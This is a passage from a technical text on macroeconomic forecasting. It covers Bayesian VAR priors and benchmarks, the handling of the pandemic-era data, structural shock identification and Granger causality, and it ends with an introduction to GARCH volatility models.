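The parameter $\lambda$ controls overall tightness. The data have no influence at $\lambda=0$, and the estimates approach least squares as $\lambda$ grows. Dividing by $\ell$ shrinks the coefficients on distant lags more strongly towards zero, so the user can include many lags without choosing a cut-off. The factor $\theta$, which is below one, also shrinks the coefficients on other variables' lags more strongly. The ratio $\sigma_i/\sigma_j$ adjusts for units, since a coefficient on GDP depends on whether GDP is measured in millions or billions. Users normally estimate each $\sigma$ from the residuals of a single-series autoregression.

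Litterman's early experiments used $\lambda=\theta=0.2$. The coefficient on a variable's own first lag then has a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the coefficient on its own fourth lag has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. For another variable in the same units, the prior standard deviations at those lags are 0.04 and 0.01. Some authors apply the cross-variable factor to the variance instead of the standard deviation, which makes the equivalent $\theta$ 0.04, so it is worth checking a paper's formula before copying its value.

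A prior centred on a random walk suits persistent series such as log prices or log employment. For growth rates and other series that return quickly to their average, the prior mean on a variable's own lag should be 0 or a moderate value. A prior mean of 1 on already differenced data pulls the forecast towards permanent changes in growth, which weakens the benchmark.

### Conjugate priors and the choice of tightness

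A prior is conjugate if the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions, so that exact formulas can replace simulation. The usual conjugate prior for a VAR gives $\Sigma$ an inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard distribution for covariance matrices. Given $\Sigma$, the coefficients are normal with mean $B_0$ and covariance $\Omega\otimes\Sigma$. In the notation used above for least squares, the posterior mean is

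$$\tilde B=(YZ'+B_0\Omega^{-1})(ZZ'+\Omega^{-1})^{-1}.$$

Software often applies shrinkage by adding artificial observations to the data and running least squares. If the innovation variance is 1, a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10 is equivalent to one extra observation with a regressor of 10 and an outcome of 0. With $K$ variables and $p$ lags, the largest matrix to invert has $Kp+1$ rows. For 131 variables and 13 lags, that is 1,704 rows, compared with 223,224 for all the coefficients at once.

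This convenient form restricts the prior. Every equation shares the same $\Omega$, and a variable's own lag in one equation is a lag of another variable in the other equations, so the prior must treat the two alike ($\theta=1$). A user who wants to shrink the lags of other variables more tightly, as Litterman did, has to give up this form and usually the exact formulas too.

The conjugate form also makes it easy to choose $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood, the density that the model assigns to the observed data after averaging over the coefficients that the prior allows:

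$$p(Y\mid\lambda)=\int p(Y\mid B,\Sigma)\,p(B,\Sigma\mid\lambda)\,dB\,d\Sigma=\prod_t p(y_t\mid y_{t-1},y_{t-2},\ldots,\lambda).$$

The product on the right measures the accuracy of a sequence of one-step forecasts, each based only on earlier data. A very loose prior lets the model fit the sample closely but makes the product small because the early forecasts are poor. The best $\lambda$ depends on how widely the estimates scatter. If there are many independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.15 and a prior mean of 0, they should scatter around zero with variance $\lambda^2+0.0225$. If their mean square is 0.0325, the marginal likelihood is highest at $\lambda=0.10$, the value in the example above. If it is 0.0225, sampling error alone accounts for the scatter and the best $\lambda$ is zero.

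In 2015 Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri published a method that gives $\lambda$ its own prior and updates that prior using the marginal likelihood. Choosing $\lambda$ again at each forecast origin prevents later outcomes from influencing it.

### Litterman's forecasts from 1980 to 1985

Litterman first tested the prior on a quarterly system of seven US variables with six lags, or 43 coefficients per equation, using forecasts from 1971 to 1975. Averaged over horizons of one to eight quarters, the unrestricted VAR's RMSFE relative to a no-change forecast was 1.62 for unemployment and 1.20 for output growth. With $\lambda=0.2$, these ratios fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Litterman had picked 0.2 after seeing this period, but any $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5 gave similar results.

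The more persuasive test used live forecasts. From May 1980 he issued a monthly forecast from a six-variable BVAR, without adjusting it by judgement, and later compared five years of these forecasts with those of three leading commercial forecasters, Chase, Data Resources and Wharton. The table shows the ratio of the BVAR's published RMSFE to that of the best commercial forecaster at each horizon. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known in advance which forecaster would be most accurate.

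| Series | Current quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| GNP price index | 1.43 | 2.23 | 1.91 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.03 | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Litterman's first forecast had unemployment rising from 6.1 percent to above 11 percent by the end of 1982, while the commercial forecasters expected a peak of about 8 percent. Unemployment reached 10.8 percent. The model did as clearly badly on prices as it did well on unemployment, and kept predicting accelerating inflation as inflation fell. Litterman later found that adding the dollar's exchange rate and share prices would have cut the one-year error for prices by 32 percent, but he did not count this in the model's favour because he had found it after the fact. The five years of forecasts include few independent ones at long horizons. The model's deficit on prices exceeded two of Litterman's simulated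 standard errors at every horizon, but its advantage on output never did.

### From three variables to 131

Litterman thought shrinkage alone was not enough for a much larger system, and in a 40-variable model he also excluded most variables from each equation. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Large Bayesian VARs*, showed that these exclusions are unnecessary if the prior becomes tighter as the system grows. They compared monthly US systems of 3, 7, 20 and 131 variables, all with 13 lags. They re-estimated each system on the latest ten years of data and evaluated it over 1971 to 2003. For each system they chose the $\lambda$ that matched the three-variable VAR's in-sample fit in the 1960s. This $\lambda$ fell from 0.262 with seven variables to 0.108 with 20 and 0.035 with 131.

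Bańbura and colleagues use the label RMSFE for a ratio of mean squared errors, so the table below reports the square roots of their values to match the definition of relative RMSFE used here. The benchmark is a random walk with drift.

| Series | Horizon | 3 variables, least squares | 7 variables | 20 variables | 131 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 month | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
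| Employment | 12 months | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Consumer prices | 1 month | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Consumer prices | 12 months | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 month | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Federal funds rate | 12 months | 1.61 | 1.27 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A system with 20 variables achieves most of the gain. The seven-variable system has 92 coefficients per equation and at most 120 observations to estimate them. Without shrinkage, its relative RMSFE for employment is 2.7 one month ahead and 4.7 twelve months ahead.

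These results also rely on a second prior, on the sum of coefficients. It shrinks the matrix $\Pi$ of the error-correction form towards zero, which pulls the system towards a VAR in differences without imposing one. The 131-variable model's relative RMSFE for the federal funds rate at twelve months was 1.39 with the Minnesota prior alone and 0.96 with both priors.

Comparison with two weak benchmarks exaggerates the large systems' gains. The three-variable VAR is weak because it uses 13 lags and no shrinkage. With lags chosen by BIC, its relative RMSFE one month ahead falls from 1.07 to 0.85 for employment and from 0.94 to 0.74 for prices. The random walk with drift is weak because, when applied to the log of consumer prices, it forecasts the average inflation of the past ten years, whatever the current rate. These weak benchmarks help explain why the BVAR in *MACROCAST*, which was compared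 with an AR(1) using real-time data, gained so much less.

### Factors and the LASSO

A factor model limits complexity by compressing the data before forecasting. Principal components are weighted averages of many series, chosen to capture as much of their joint variation as possible. A factor-augmented VAR (FAVAR) adds a few of them to a small VAR. Bańbura and colleagues added three factors from the 131 series to their three variables. With lags chosen by BIC, the FAVAR's relative RMSFE one month ahead was 0.72 for employment, 0.72 for prices and 0.98 for the interest rate. These results were close to the large BVAR's except on the interest rate. With 13 lags and no shrinkage, the FAVAR's error for employment was 1.74 times the random walk's, so a forecaster who adds factors still needs to control the number of lags.

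A factor model and a BVAR should forecast with similar accuracy when a few forces drive most of the series and make them move closely together, because both then use much the same information. The factor model keeps a few common movements in full and discards the rest, whereas the BVAR keeps every movement in part and shrinks the poorly measured ones more.

In a LASSO VAR, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If the penalty moves a single coefficient's estimate 0.20 towards zero, an estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.10 and one of 0.15 becomes exactly zero. The shrinkage in the Bayesian example above would multiply both by 0.31, giving 0.09 and 0.05. The LASSO therefore suits a system in which only a few lags matter, whereas Litterman's case for shrinkage rested on the view that useful information is spread thinly across many series. Among closely related macroeconomic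 series, the LASSO may keep one and drop its near-duplicates, and a small change in the sample can change which one it keeps. This need not harm the forecast much, but it makes the selection poor evidence about which variables matter.

### Letting volatility and coefficients change

Everything so far assumes one covariance matrix for all dates. A stochastic volatility model lets the standard deviation of each innovation drift, typically as a random walk in logs:

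$$\log\sigma_{i,t}=\log\sigma_{i,t-1}+\zeta_{i,t}.$$

The term $\zeta_{i,t}$ is a random disturbance to volatility, whereas in a GARCH model past surprises fully determine the next variance. Stochastic volatility widens forecast intervals in turbulent times and narrows them in calm ones. It can also improve the point forecast because estimation gives less weight to noisy periods. However, the simple conjugate formulas no longer apply, so the user has to estimate the model by simulation.

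A time-varying-parameter VAR lets the coefficients drift as well, $a_t=a_{t-1}+\eta_t$. This allows for changes such as a new central bank policy, but a separate path for every coefficient is a great deal to estimate. If the prior on $\eta_t$ is loose, the model overfits; if it is tight, the coefficients barely move, even in a crisis. Hardy and Korobilis (2025), in *Learning from crises*, replace the random disturbance with observed indicators:

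$$a_t=a_{t-1}+\gamma Z_{t-1}.$$

Here $Z$ holds indicators such as financial uncertainty and consumer sentiment, and $\gamma$ measures how much each indicator moves each coefficient. The model becomes a regression with interaction terms. A horseshoe prior shrinks small effects almost to zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged, which limits how many indicators affect the coefficients.

They tested this adaptive-parameter VAR by forecasting US industrial production, inflation and the federal funds rate, using two lags, 12 indicators and monthly data from 1985 to 2023. Forecasting began halfway through the sample. The table shows their ratios of mean squared errors converted to relative RMSFEs against a constant VAR estimated by least squares.

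| Model | Production, 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | Inflation, 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant BVAR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Stochastic volatility | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Random-walk coefficients | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Adaptive coefficients | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

For production three months ahead, stochastic volatility with constant coefficients accounted for most of the improvement. Adaptive coefficients helped more with inflation, though their forecasts two years ahead were 2 percent worse than those from least squares. A FAVAR that condensed the same indicators into an ordinary factor gave the best production forecasts one month ahead, with a relative RMSFE of 0.88, but was worse than least squares from three months on.

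The choice of indicators weakens the evidence somewhat, because Hardy and Korobilis selected ones that had captured important breaks in the past. A forecaster in 2006 could not have known which indicators would do so in 2008 or 2020. Litterman made the same complaint in 1986 about models whose detailed energy sectors forecast the 1970s well in hindsight. Stochastic volatility does not require choosing indicators, so it is the safer default for a benchmark.

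### The observations from March 2020

US unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points in March 2020, about seven times its typical monthly change, and by another 10 points in April. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) estimated a monthly VAR of employment, unemployment, consumption and prices on data from December 1988 to May 2020. They found that the innovations of March, April and May had standard deviations about 17, 70 and 20 times normal.

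Least squares minimizes squared residuals, so an April surprise of 70 standard deviations counts as much as 4,900 ordinary ones, in a sample of only 378 months. The estimates shift to fit that month. When Lenza and Primiceri treated the three months as ordinary data, the estimated responses to a shock became explosive and the forecasts unreasonable. The preferred $\lambda$ also rose sharply, because fitting such extreme movements requires coefficients far from the prior. Marginal-likelihood tuning therefore offers no protection, since it loosens the prior when the data are least reliable.

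Their remedy is to multiply all innovations in a given month by a common factor $s_t$:

$$y_t=c+A_1y_{t-1}+\cdots+A_py_{t-p}+s_tu_t.$$

The factor equals 1 until February 2020, takes a separate value in each of the next three months, and then decays towards 1. Dividing the equation by $s_t$ restores a constant variance, so any standard estimator works on the rescaled data. April 2020 receives a weight of about 1/4,900. The user estimates the three factors and the rate of decay together with $\lambda$. If the factor is 20 in May and decays by 20 percent a month, the centre of their prior, it is about 16 in June and still 2.3 the following May.

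Dropping the three months gave almost the same coefficients, but the resulting forecast intervals ignored the turbulence. According to the 2020 paper, this "vastly underestimates uncertainty". Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, softened the claim to "may underestimate uncertainty". Dropping the months is a defensible shortcut for comparing point forecasts some years after the pandemic, but not for intervals or densities made in 2020 and 2021.

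A common factor is an approximation, since the pandemic disturbed employment more than prices. It also assumes that only the size of shocks changed, not how they spread through the economy. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) instead treats the pandemic as a separate influence on the economy by adding a COVID variable to a VAR of unemployment and industrial production. Ordinary stochastic volatility may adapt too slowly, because the model uses past data to estimate how much volatility can change in a month. Some versions therefore allow for outliers, although in Hardy and Korobilis's US results one such version was about as accurate as plain stochastic volatility. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) still uses rescaling, adapted to quarterly data.

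### Specifying a strong BVAR benchmark

A carefully built BVAR is still hard to beat. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2025) found that the better pretrained models forecast about as well as BVARs and factor models, or slightly worse. Carriero and colleagues' later model, MACROCAST, beats its BVAR benchmark, but they trained it partly on series simulated from BVARs. With the following specification, a competing model is unlikely to win because of flaws in the benchmark.

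1. Run a small system of three to seven variables and a medium one of about 20. If the competitor uses a large dataset, give the BVAR access to the same series.
2. Match the prior mean to the data: 1 on the own first lag for persistent series in levels, and 0 or a moderate value for growth rates.
3. Include at least 12 lags in monthly data or four in quarterly data, with the prior tightening at longer lags.
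4. Calculate the scales $\sigma_i$ from data available at the forecast origin, and keep pandemic months out of them.
5. Choose $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood at each origin, or on a training period that ends before the test begins, and report the values. A $\lambda$ that jumps in 2020 means that the pandemic months need treatment.
6. For a system in levels, add the sum-of-coefficients prior and check for explosive roots.
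7. Use stochastic volatility if the comparison covers intervals or densities. For samples that include 2020, rescale the extreme months or use a version that allows for outliers.
8. Report an AR model and a small least-squares VAR with selected lags beside the BVAR. If either one beats it clearly on a series, use that model as the benchmark there.

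## Identifying economic shocks, and why forecasting does not require it

The VARs described so far can forecast next year's inflation, but they cannot estimate how much lower inflation would be if the central bank raised interest rates by a point. Economists call such a model, with its lag coefficients and the covariance matrix of its innovations, the reduced form. The structural form also describes the economic events behind the innovations, such as a policy decision or a fall in consumer demand. The innovation in an interest rate equation is not itself a policy decision in this sense, because it includes the bank's reaction to news about output and inflation that arrived in the same quarter.

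### The missing restrictions

Suppose that each innovation is a combination of structural shocks, $u_t=D\varepsilon_t$. The shocks in $\varepsilon_t$ are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a variance of 1, which only fixes its units. Column $j$ of $D$ holds the immediate effects of shock $j$ on all the variables. The covariance matrix of the innovations is then

$$\Sigma=DD'.$$

With $K$ variables, $D$ has $K^2$ unknown entries. Because $\Sigma$ is symmetric, it has only $K(K+1)/2$ distinct ones. The shortfall is

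$$K^2-\frac{K(K+1)}{2}=\frac{K(K-1)}{2},$$

which is one restriction for two variables, three for three variables and 190 for twenty. A longer sample does not reduce the shortfall, since it only makes the estimate of $\Sigma$ more precise.

Any solution for $D$ leads to infinitely many others. Let $Q$ be a rotation, a matrix with $QQ'=I$, and replace $D$ by $DQ$ and the shocks by $Q'\varepsilon_t$. The new shocks are still uncorrelated with unit variance, and

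$$(DQ)(DQ)'=DD'=\Sigma,\qquad (DQ)(Q'\varepsilon_t)=D\varepsilon_t=u_t.$$

The innovations, intercepts and lag coefficients do not depend on $Q$, so neither do the point forecasts or their error variances. If the shocks are normal, the whole forecast distribution is normal too, so it does not depend on $Q$ either.

A forecaster therefore does not have to choose a rotation, and two least-squares VARs that differ only in the order of their variables are the same benchmark. But imposing more than $K(K-1)/2$ restrictions may constrain $\Sigma$ or the lag coefficients, which can change the forecasts. The order of the variables can also affect the forecast intervals of some BVARs with stochastic volatility, because these models build the changing covariance matrix from a triangular one.

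### One covariance matrix, five answers

In the earlier two-variable example, the innovations each had a variance of 1, and their covariance was 0.5. The variables could be quarterly output growth and inflation, and the two structural shocks could be to demand and supply. A variance decomposition gives the share of a variable's forecast error variance that comes from each shock. The table shows the demand shock's share for inflation, one quarter ahead, under five assumptions.

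| Assumption | Effect of demand on growth | Effect of demand on inflation | Demand's share of inflation's error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply does not affect growth within the quarter | 1.00 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Demand does not affect inflation within the quarter | 0.87 | 0 | 0% |
| Demand has no lasting effect on the level of output | −0.24 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Demand moves both variables the same way, supply moves them in opposite ways | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 25% to 100% |
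| An instrument for demand has 0.3 times the covariance with inflation's innovation that it has with growth's | 0.97 | 0.29 | 9% |

The top two rows come from recursive orderings, which make $D$ triangular. With growth ordered first and then inflation first, the matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.87\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.87&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with demand in the left column. Both reproduce $\Sigma$. Squaring the entries in the bottom row gives the shares for inflation, 0.25 and 0.75 in one case and 0 and 1 in the other.

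An impulse response traces the effect of a shock over time. In a VAR(1), the response after $h$ periods is $A^hD$. With the coefficients of the earlier example and growth ordered first, a demand shock raises inflation by 0.50 on impact, 0.55 a quarter later and 0.50 the quarter after that. If inflation is ordered first, the responses are 0, 0.17 and 0.21. The two orderings give identical forecasts, but at a horizon of two quarters, demand's share of the forecast error variance for inflation is 33 percent with growth first and 2 percent with inflation first.

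### What the restrictions assume and how they fail

A recursive ordering is an assumption about timing. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) places defence and other government spending ahead of consumption, investment, revenue and GDP, which assumes that spending does not react to output within the same period. This assumption is plausible if budgets take months to change, but less so if some spending rises automatically in a recession. The paper checks that its estimated shocks are uncorrelated to within rounding error, but every other ordering would also pass this check, so it confirms only that the arithmetic is correct.

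Even when the timing assumption is correct, the identified shock may combine several economic causes. *Impulse Response Inference for Matrix Autoregressions* (2026) orders energy inflation ahead of food and core inflation, assuming that energy prices do not react to the other two within the month. The resulting energy shock still combines disturbances to energy supply and energy demand, which can have quite different effects on the general price level.

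Long-run restrictions, which Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah introduced in 1989, limit a shock's total effect instead of its immediate one. In the example, the total effects on the level of output and on cumulated inflation are $(I-A)^{-1}D$. The top row of $(I-A)^{-1}$ is 2.31 and 0.77, so demand can leave the level of output unchanged in the long run only if its immediate effect on inflation is −3 times its effect on growth. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends comparing the signs of estimated responses with economic theory after a recursive identification. Here, a demand shock that raises inflation would have to reduce growth, which contradicts theory, so either the restriction or the label is wrong. Long-run restrictions are also sensitive to estimation error. In a single-variable AR(1), raising the coefficient from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the long-run effect of a shock,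 and a few decades of data may not distinguish the two values.

Sign restrictions assume less and usually leave a range of answers. A researcher draws many random rotations, calculates the responses each one implies and keeps the rotations whose responses have the required signs. *A Three-Factor Hull-White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (2026) identifies a monetary tightening by requiring that the policy rate rise on impact and that share returns fall that week and stay below their baseline for two more weeks. It imposes no sign on the responses of economic activity or inflation. The restriction on share returns lasts three weeks because a one-week version admitted rotations in which they recovered immediately.

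Sign restrictions can be wrong even when some rotations satisfy them. *Beyond Validity* (2026) points out that wrong restrictions can leave a set of responses that excludes the true one. A normal likelihood is the same for every rotation in the set, so a median response partly reflects how the researcher drew the rotations. Adding restrictions narrows the range of responses, but each one needs its own justification. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) allows for limits on the size of responses and for narrative restrictions, which concern the shocks in particular historical episodes.

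An external instrument is a series from outside the VAR that is correlated with the shock of interest and uncorrelated with all the others. For monetary policy, researchers often use the change in interest rate futures within minutes of a central bank announcement. If $z_t$ is the instrument, $d$ is the column of $D$ for the shock and $\kappa$ is the covariance between the instrument and the shock, then

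$$E[z_tu_t]=\kappa d.$$

The unknown $\kappa$ cancels from the ratio of any two entries, so the ratios give the relative effects, and $\Sigma$ then determines their scale. The method fails if the announcement also reveals what the bank knows about the economy, because the instrument is then correlated with other shocks. If $\kappa$ is close to zero, the estimate is a ratio of two small, noisy numbers and can be far from the true value.

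Changes in volatility can also supply the missing equations. If $D$ stays fixed while the shocks' variances change in different proportions between two periods, the two periods' covariance matrices provide $K^2+K$ equations for the $K^2$ entries of $D$ and the $K$ variance ratios. This separates the shocks but does not show which economic shock each one is. *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity* (2026) separates ten shocks this way and labels as monetary policy the one that contributes most to the immediate forecast error in the federal funds rate. That label is an economic judgement, and a large shock to the demand for credit might also meet the criterion.

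Researchers often estimate impulse responses by local projection, which runs a separate regression for each horizon, instead of iterating a VAR. *Local Projections or Vector Autoregressions?* shows that this choice does not affect identification.

### Granger causality is about prediction

One variable Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other, given everything else in the information set. In a linear VAR, the test is whether the first variable's lags all have zero coefficients in the second variable's equation. The result, like a forecast, does not depend on the rotation chosen to identify the shocks.

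The word "causes" in "Granger-causes" is misleading. If a central bank raises interest rates when it expects inflation, high rates can predict high inflation even though they reduce it. Cooley and LeRoy (1985) also observe in *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics* that, under certain conditions, a perfectly controlled target becomes unpredictable noise, so the policy instrument does not Granger-cause the target even though it controls it.

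They give the algebra for a system of money $m$ and income $y$:

$$m_t=\alpha y_t+\beta_1m_{t-1}+\beta_2y_{t-1}+\varepsilon^m_t,\qquad y_t=\gamma m_t+\delta_1m_{t-1}+\delta_2y_{t-1}+\varepsilon^y_t.$$

Solving for the reduced form, the coefficient on past income in the money equation is

$$\frac{\beta_2+\alpha\delta_2}{1-\alpha\gamma}.$$

A Granger test checks whether this coefficient is zero. To measure the effect of money on income, however, an economist needs to know whether $\alpha$ is zero, meaning that money does not respond to income within the period. If $\alpha=0.4$, $\delta_2=0.5$ and $\beta_2=-0.2$, income does not Granger-cause money, even though money responds strongly to income. The test can therefore provide evidence that current or past income affects money, but it cannot establish that neither does.

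The result of a Granger-causality test can also change with the variables in the system. In 1972 Sims found that money Granger-caused income but not the reverse. When he later added an interest rate, its innovations explained most of the joint movement of money and income. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, proposed calling Granger causality "precedence".

### Sims and his critics

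Sims had good reasons to distrust the restrictions in the large models of the 1970s. Besides the objections described earlier, *Macroeconomics and Reality* argues that expectations undermine restrictions that otherwise look safe. For example, the weather in Brazil does not alter Americans' taste for coffee, so it ought to shift supply but not demand. But Americans who read about a frost may stockpile coffee before the price rises, so the weather belongs in the demand equation too. Assuming that people forecast prices optimally can restore identification in principle, but Sims argued that this works only if the economist knows the lag lengths in advance.

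Cooley and LeRoy replied that VAR users had brought back strong assumptions without defending them. A triangular $D$ needs support from theory if it is a claim about which variables react first. It needs no justification if it is just a convenient way to rewrite the innovations, but then its impulse responses have no causal meaning. Their test is whether a question has the same answer in every observationally equivalent version of the model. Questions about forecasts and Granger causality pass this test, but questions about impulse responses and variance decompositions do not.

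They also rejected the common defence that the ordering is harmless if changing it barely affects the results. The ordering makes no difference when the innovations are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated innovations need not be structural shocks. If $\Sigma=I$, every rotation still fits equally well, and the recursive orderings all give the same one, in which each variable has its own shock.

Leamer reached much the same conclusion. He assumed that VARs are useful for forecasting, but held that causal conclusions require theory unless someone has directly tried the change in question. He was also uncomfortable with the older approach, which treats doubtful restrictions as certain. He proposed expressing these restrictions as prior distributions and reporting how the conclusions change with the prior.

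The critics' logic was right, and researchers who use structural VARs have since largely accepted it by stating their restrictions openly. They still disagree about whether particular restrictions are credible. Neither the two critiques nor this disagreement weakens the VAR as a forecasting benchmark.

### The Lucas critique

Leamer defined a parameter as structural if it stays the same under a specified set of changes to the system. Robert Lucas had argued in 1976 that the coefficients of macroeconometric models change when policy rules change, because people adjust their expectations to the new rule.

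Suppose spending falls by one unit for each one-point rise in the interest rate people expect next quarter, and the rate follows $i_{t+1}=\rho i_t+e_{t+1}$. People who understand this expect a rate of $\rho i_t$, so a regression of spending on the current rate has a coefficient of $-\rho$. With $\rho=0.9$, the estimate is −0.9. If the central bank adopts a rule under which rate changes fade quickly, with $\rho=0.3$, the true coefficient becomes −0.3, and the old estimate is three times the true value. Spending responds to the expected rate in the same way under both rules, but the regression coefficient also depends on $\rho$, which the rule changes.

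Even a correct $D$ gives only the effect of a surprise under the existing rule, which may differ from the effect of adopting a new rule. The critique also matters for forecasting, but only once the rule has changed. How much it matters in practice is an empirical question, and Leamer complained that economists had accepted Lucas's view with little evidence, mostly by assuming that expectations had already settled.

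### What a machine-learning forecaster would need

Like a VAR, a machine-learning model that forecasts several variables yields a covariance matrix of one-step errors but does not identify the shocks that produced them. Modelling the past more flexibly does not supply this missing information. Chen and Wang make this point about neural networks generally, noting that a simulated rate increase is not automatically a policy intervention and that a transformer's attention weights are not a test of Granger causality.

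The distinction between forecasting and identifying shocks is easy to miss because some foundation models accept hypothetical futures. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026) introduced BISTRO, a transformer fine-tuned on its large collection of macroeconomic data. As *Conditional Neural SDEs for Financial Time-Series Generation* (2026) explains, a user can supply future paths for some variables and obtain forecasts of others. In the example above, assuming growth one point higher than forecast raises the same-quarter inflation forecast by 0.5, whichever row of the table is true. But a demand shock that raises growth by one point changes inflation by 0.5, 0, −3, anything from 0.5 to 2, or 0.3, depending on the row. The conditional forecast is useful for a stress test, which examines what usually accompanies a recession, but it does not give the effect of a policy that causes one.

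To estimate the effect of a shock, a user could collect the model's out-of-sample one-step errors and use a defensible restriction to identify one column of $D$. The user would then add that column to the latest observation and compare the new forecast with the original. In a VAR, this reproduces the impulse response. In a nonlinear model, the estimated effect can depend on the shock's size and sign and on recent history. If the pretraining data included the historical outcomes, the model's errors will tend to understate the real surprises. *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* (2025) combines a 22-variable VAR with factors built from regression trees and still uses sign restrictions to identify its shocks.

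*Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2026) shows that, in a broad class of linear models, one can evaluate a new policy rule with only good forecasts and the causal effects of changes in current and expected future interest rates. This holds if the rule affects private behaviour only through the path of the interest rate. A new rule is then equivalent to a suitable sequence of announced surprises under the old one, which answers the Lucas critique within that class. The forecasts do not require identified shocks and can use a small set of variables if these include the main predictors. An accurate machine-learning model could therefore supply the forecasts, but the causal effects have to come from elsewhere.

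Most of the evidence on those effects concerns short-lived rate changes. In two of the three cases that Caravello and colleagues studied, including the recession after 2007 with no lower bound imposed on interest rates, results based on this evidence alone were close to those of a fuller method that also used structural models. For the inflation that began in 2021, the results depended on the effects of rates expected far in the future, and models that fit the evidence on short-lived changes differed on those effects. In standard models, promises about future rates could have reduced inflation with little short-run loss of output. In models where firms give less weight to the distant future when setting prices, such promises would have been ineffective.

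Another possibility is to train on simulated economies. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trains a transformer partly on data from a structural model and proposes, as future work, simulating alternative policy rules to generate more data. The transformer could then learn how behaviour changes with the rule, but only under the structural model's assumptions. If that model exaggerated the effect of promises about future interest rates, the transformer probably would too.

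## Estimating a GARCH model and forecasting variance

The least-squares VARs described earlier assume that innovations have the same covariance matrix at every date. In *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, Engle (1982) called the assumption of a constant one-period forecast variance implausible and proposed the ARCH model.

### From ARCH to GARCH(1,1)

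The return on day $t$ is

$$r_t=\mu+e_t,\qquad e_t=\sigma_tz_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean return, $\sigma_t$ is the volatility given the information available on day $t-1$, and $z_t$ is a standardized innovation with a conditional mean of zero and a conditional variance of one. An autoregression can replace the constant $\mu$, but for daily returns it rarely makes much difference. Engle's ARCH($q$) model makes the next variance a weighted sum of the last $q$ squared innovations:

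$$\sigma^2_{t+1}=\omega+\alpha_1e_t^2+\cdots+\alpha_qe_{t-q+1}^2.$$

In practice this often takes many lags. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added past variances to the equation. With one lag of each, the result is GARCH(1,1):

$$\sigma^2_{t+1}=\omega+\alpha e_t^2+\beta\sigma_t^2.$$

Repeatedly substituting for the earlier variance gives

$$\sigma^2_{t+1}=\frac{\omega}{1-\beta}+\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^ke_{t-k}^2,$$

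which is an ARCH model with infinitely many lags and only three parameters. Take $\omega=0.02$, $\alpha=0.08$ and $\beta=0.90$, with returns in percent and variances therefore in squared percent. The weight is 0.08 on the latest squared innovation, 0.072 on the one before and 0.065 on the one before that. About 90 percent of the total weight falls on the last 22 days.

The variance is always positive if $\omega>0$ and neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ is negative. In models with more lags, an individual coefficient can sometimes be negative, as long as none of the weights in the infinite sum is negative (Bollerslev, Engle and Nelson, 1994, *ARCH Models*).

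To find the long-run variance $\bar\sigma^2$, take the average of both sides of the GARCH equation. The squared innovation and the conditional variance have the same average, so

$$\bar\sigma^2=\omega+(\alpha+\beta)\bar\sigma^2,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{\omega}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

In the example, the long-run variance is 0.02/0.02 = 1, which corresponds to a daily volatility of 1 percent, or about 16 percent a year. The formula requires $\alpha+\beta<1$, the condition for covariance stationarity, meaning a finite and constant long-run variance.

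If the sum is one or more, the long-run variance is infinite, but the process may still settle into a stable distribution. Apart from the addition of $\omega$, each day multiplies the variance by $\beta+\alpha z_t^2$. With normal innovations this factor is below one on about 74 percent of days in the example, and an occasional large $z_t$ pushes it well above one. Daniel Nelson showed in 1990 that the variance does not explode as long as the average logarithm of the factor is negative,

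$$E[\log(\beta+\alpha z_t^2)]<0.$$

This condition is weaker than $\alpha+\beta<1$. Bollerslev, Engle and Nelson give the extreme example of an ARCH(1) model with normal innovations and $\alpha=3$, which satisfies the weaker condition.

### The forecast after a 3 percent surprise

Suppose that the variance is at its long-run level of 1 and the return is 3 percentage points away from its mean, in either direction. The next day's variance is

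$$0.02+0.08\times 3^2+0.90\times 1=1.64,$$

so volatility rises from 1 to 1.28 percent. After a day with no surprise at all, the variance would fall only to 0.92. A single day can therefore raise the forecast far more than it can lower it.

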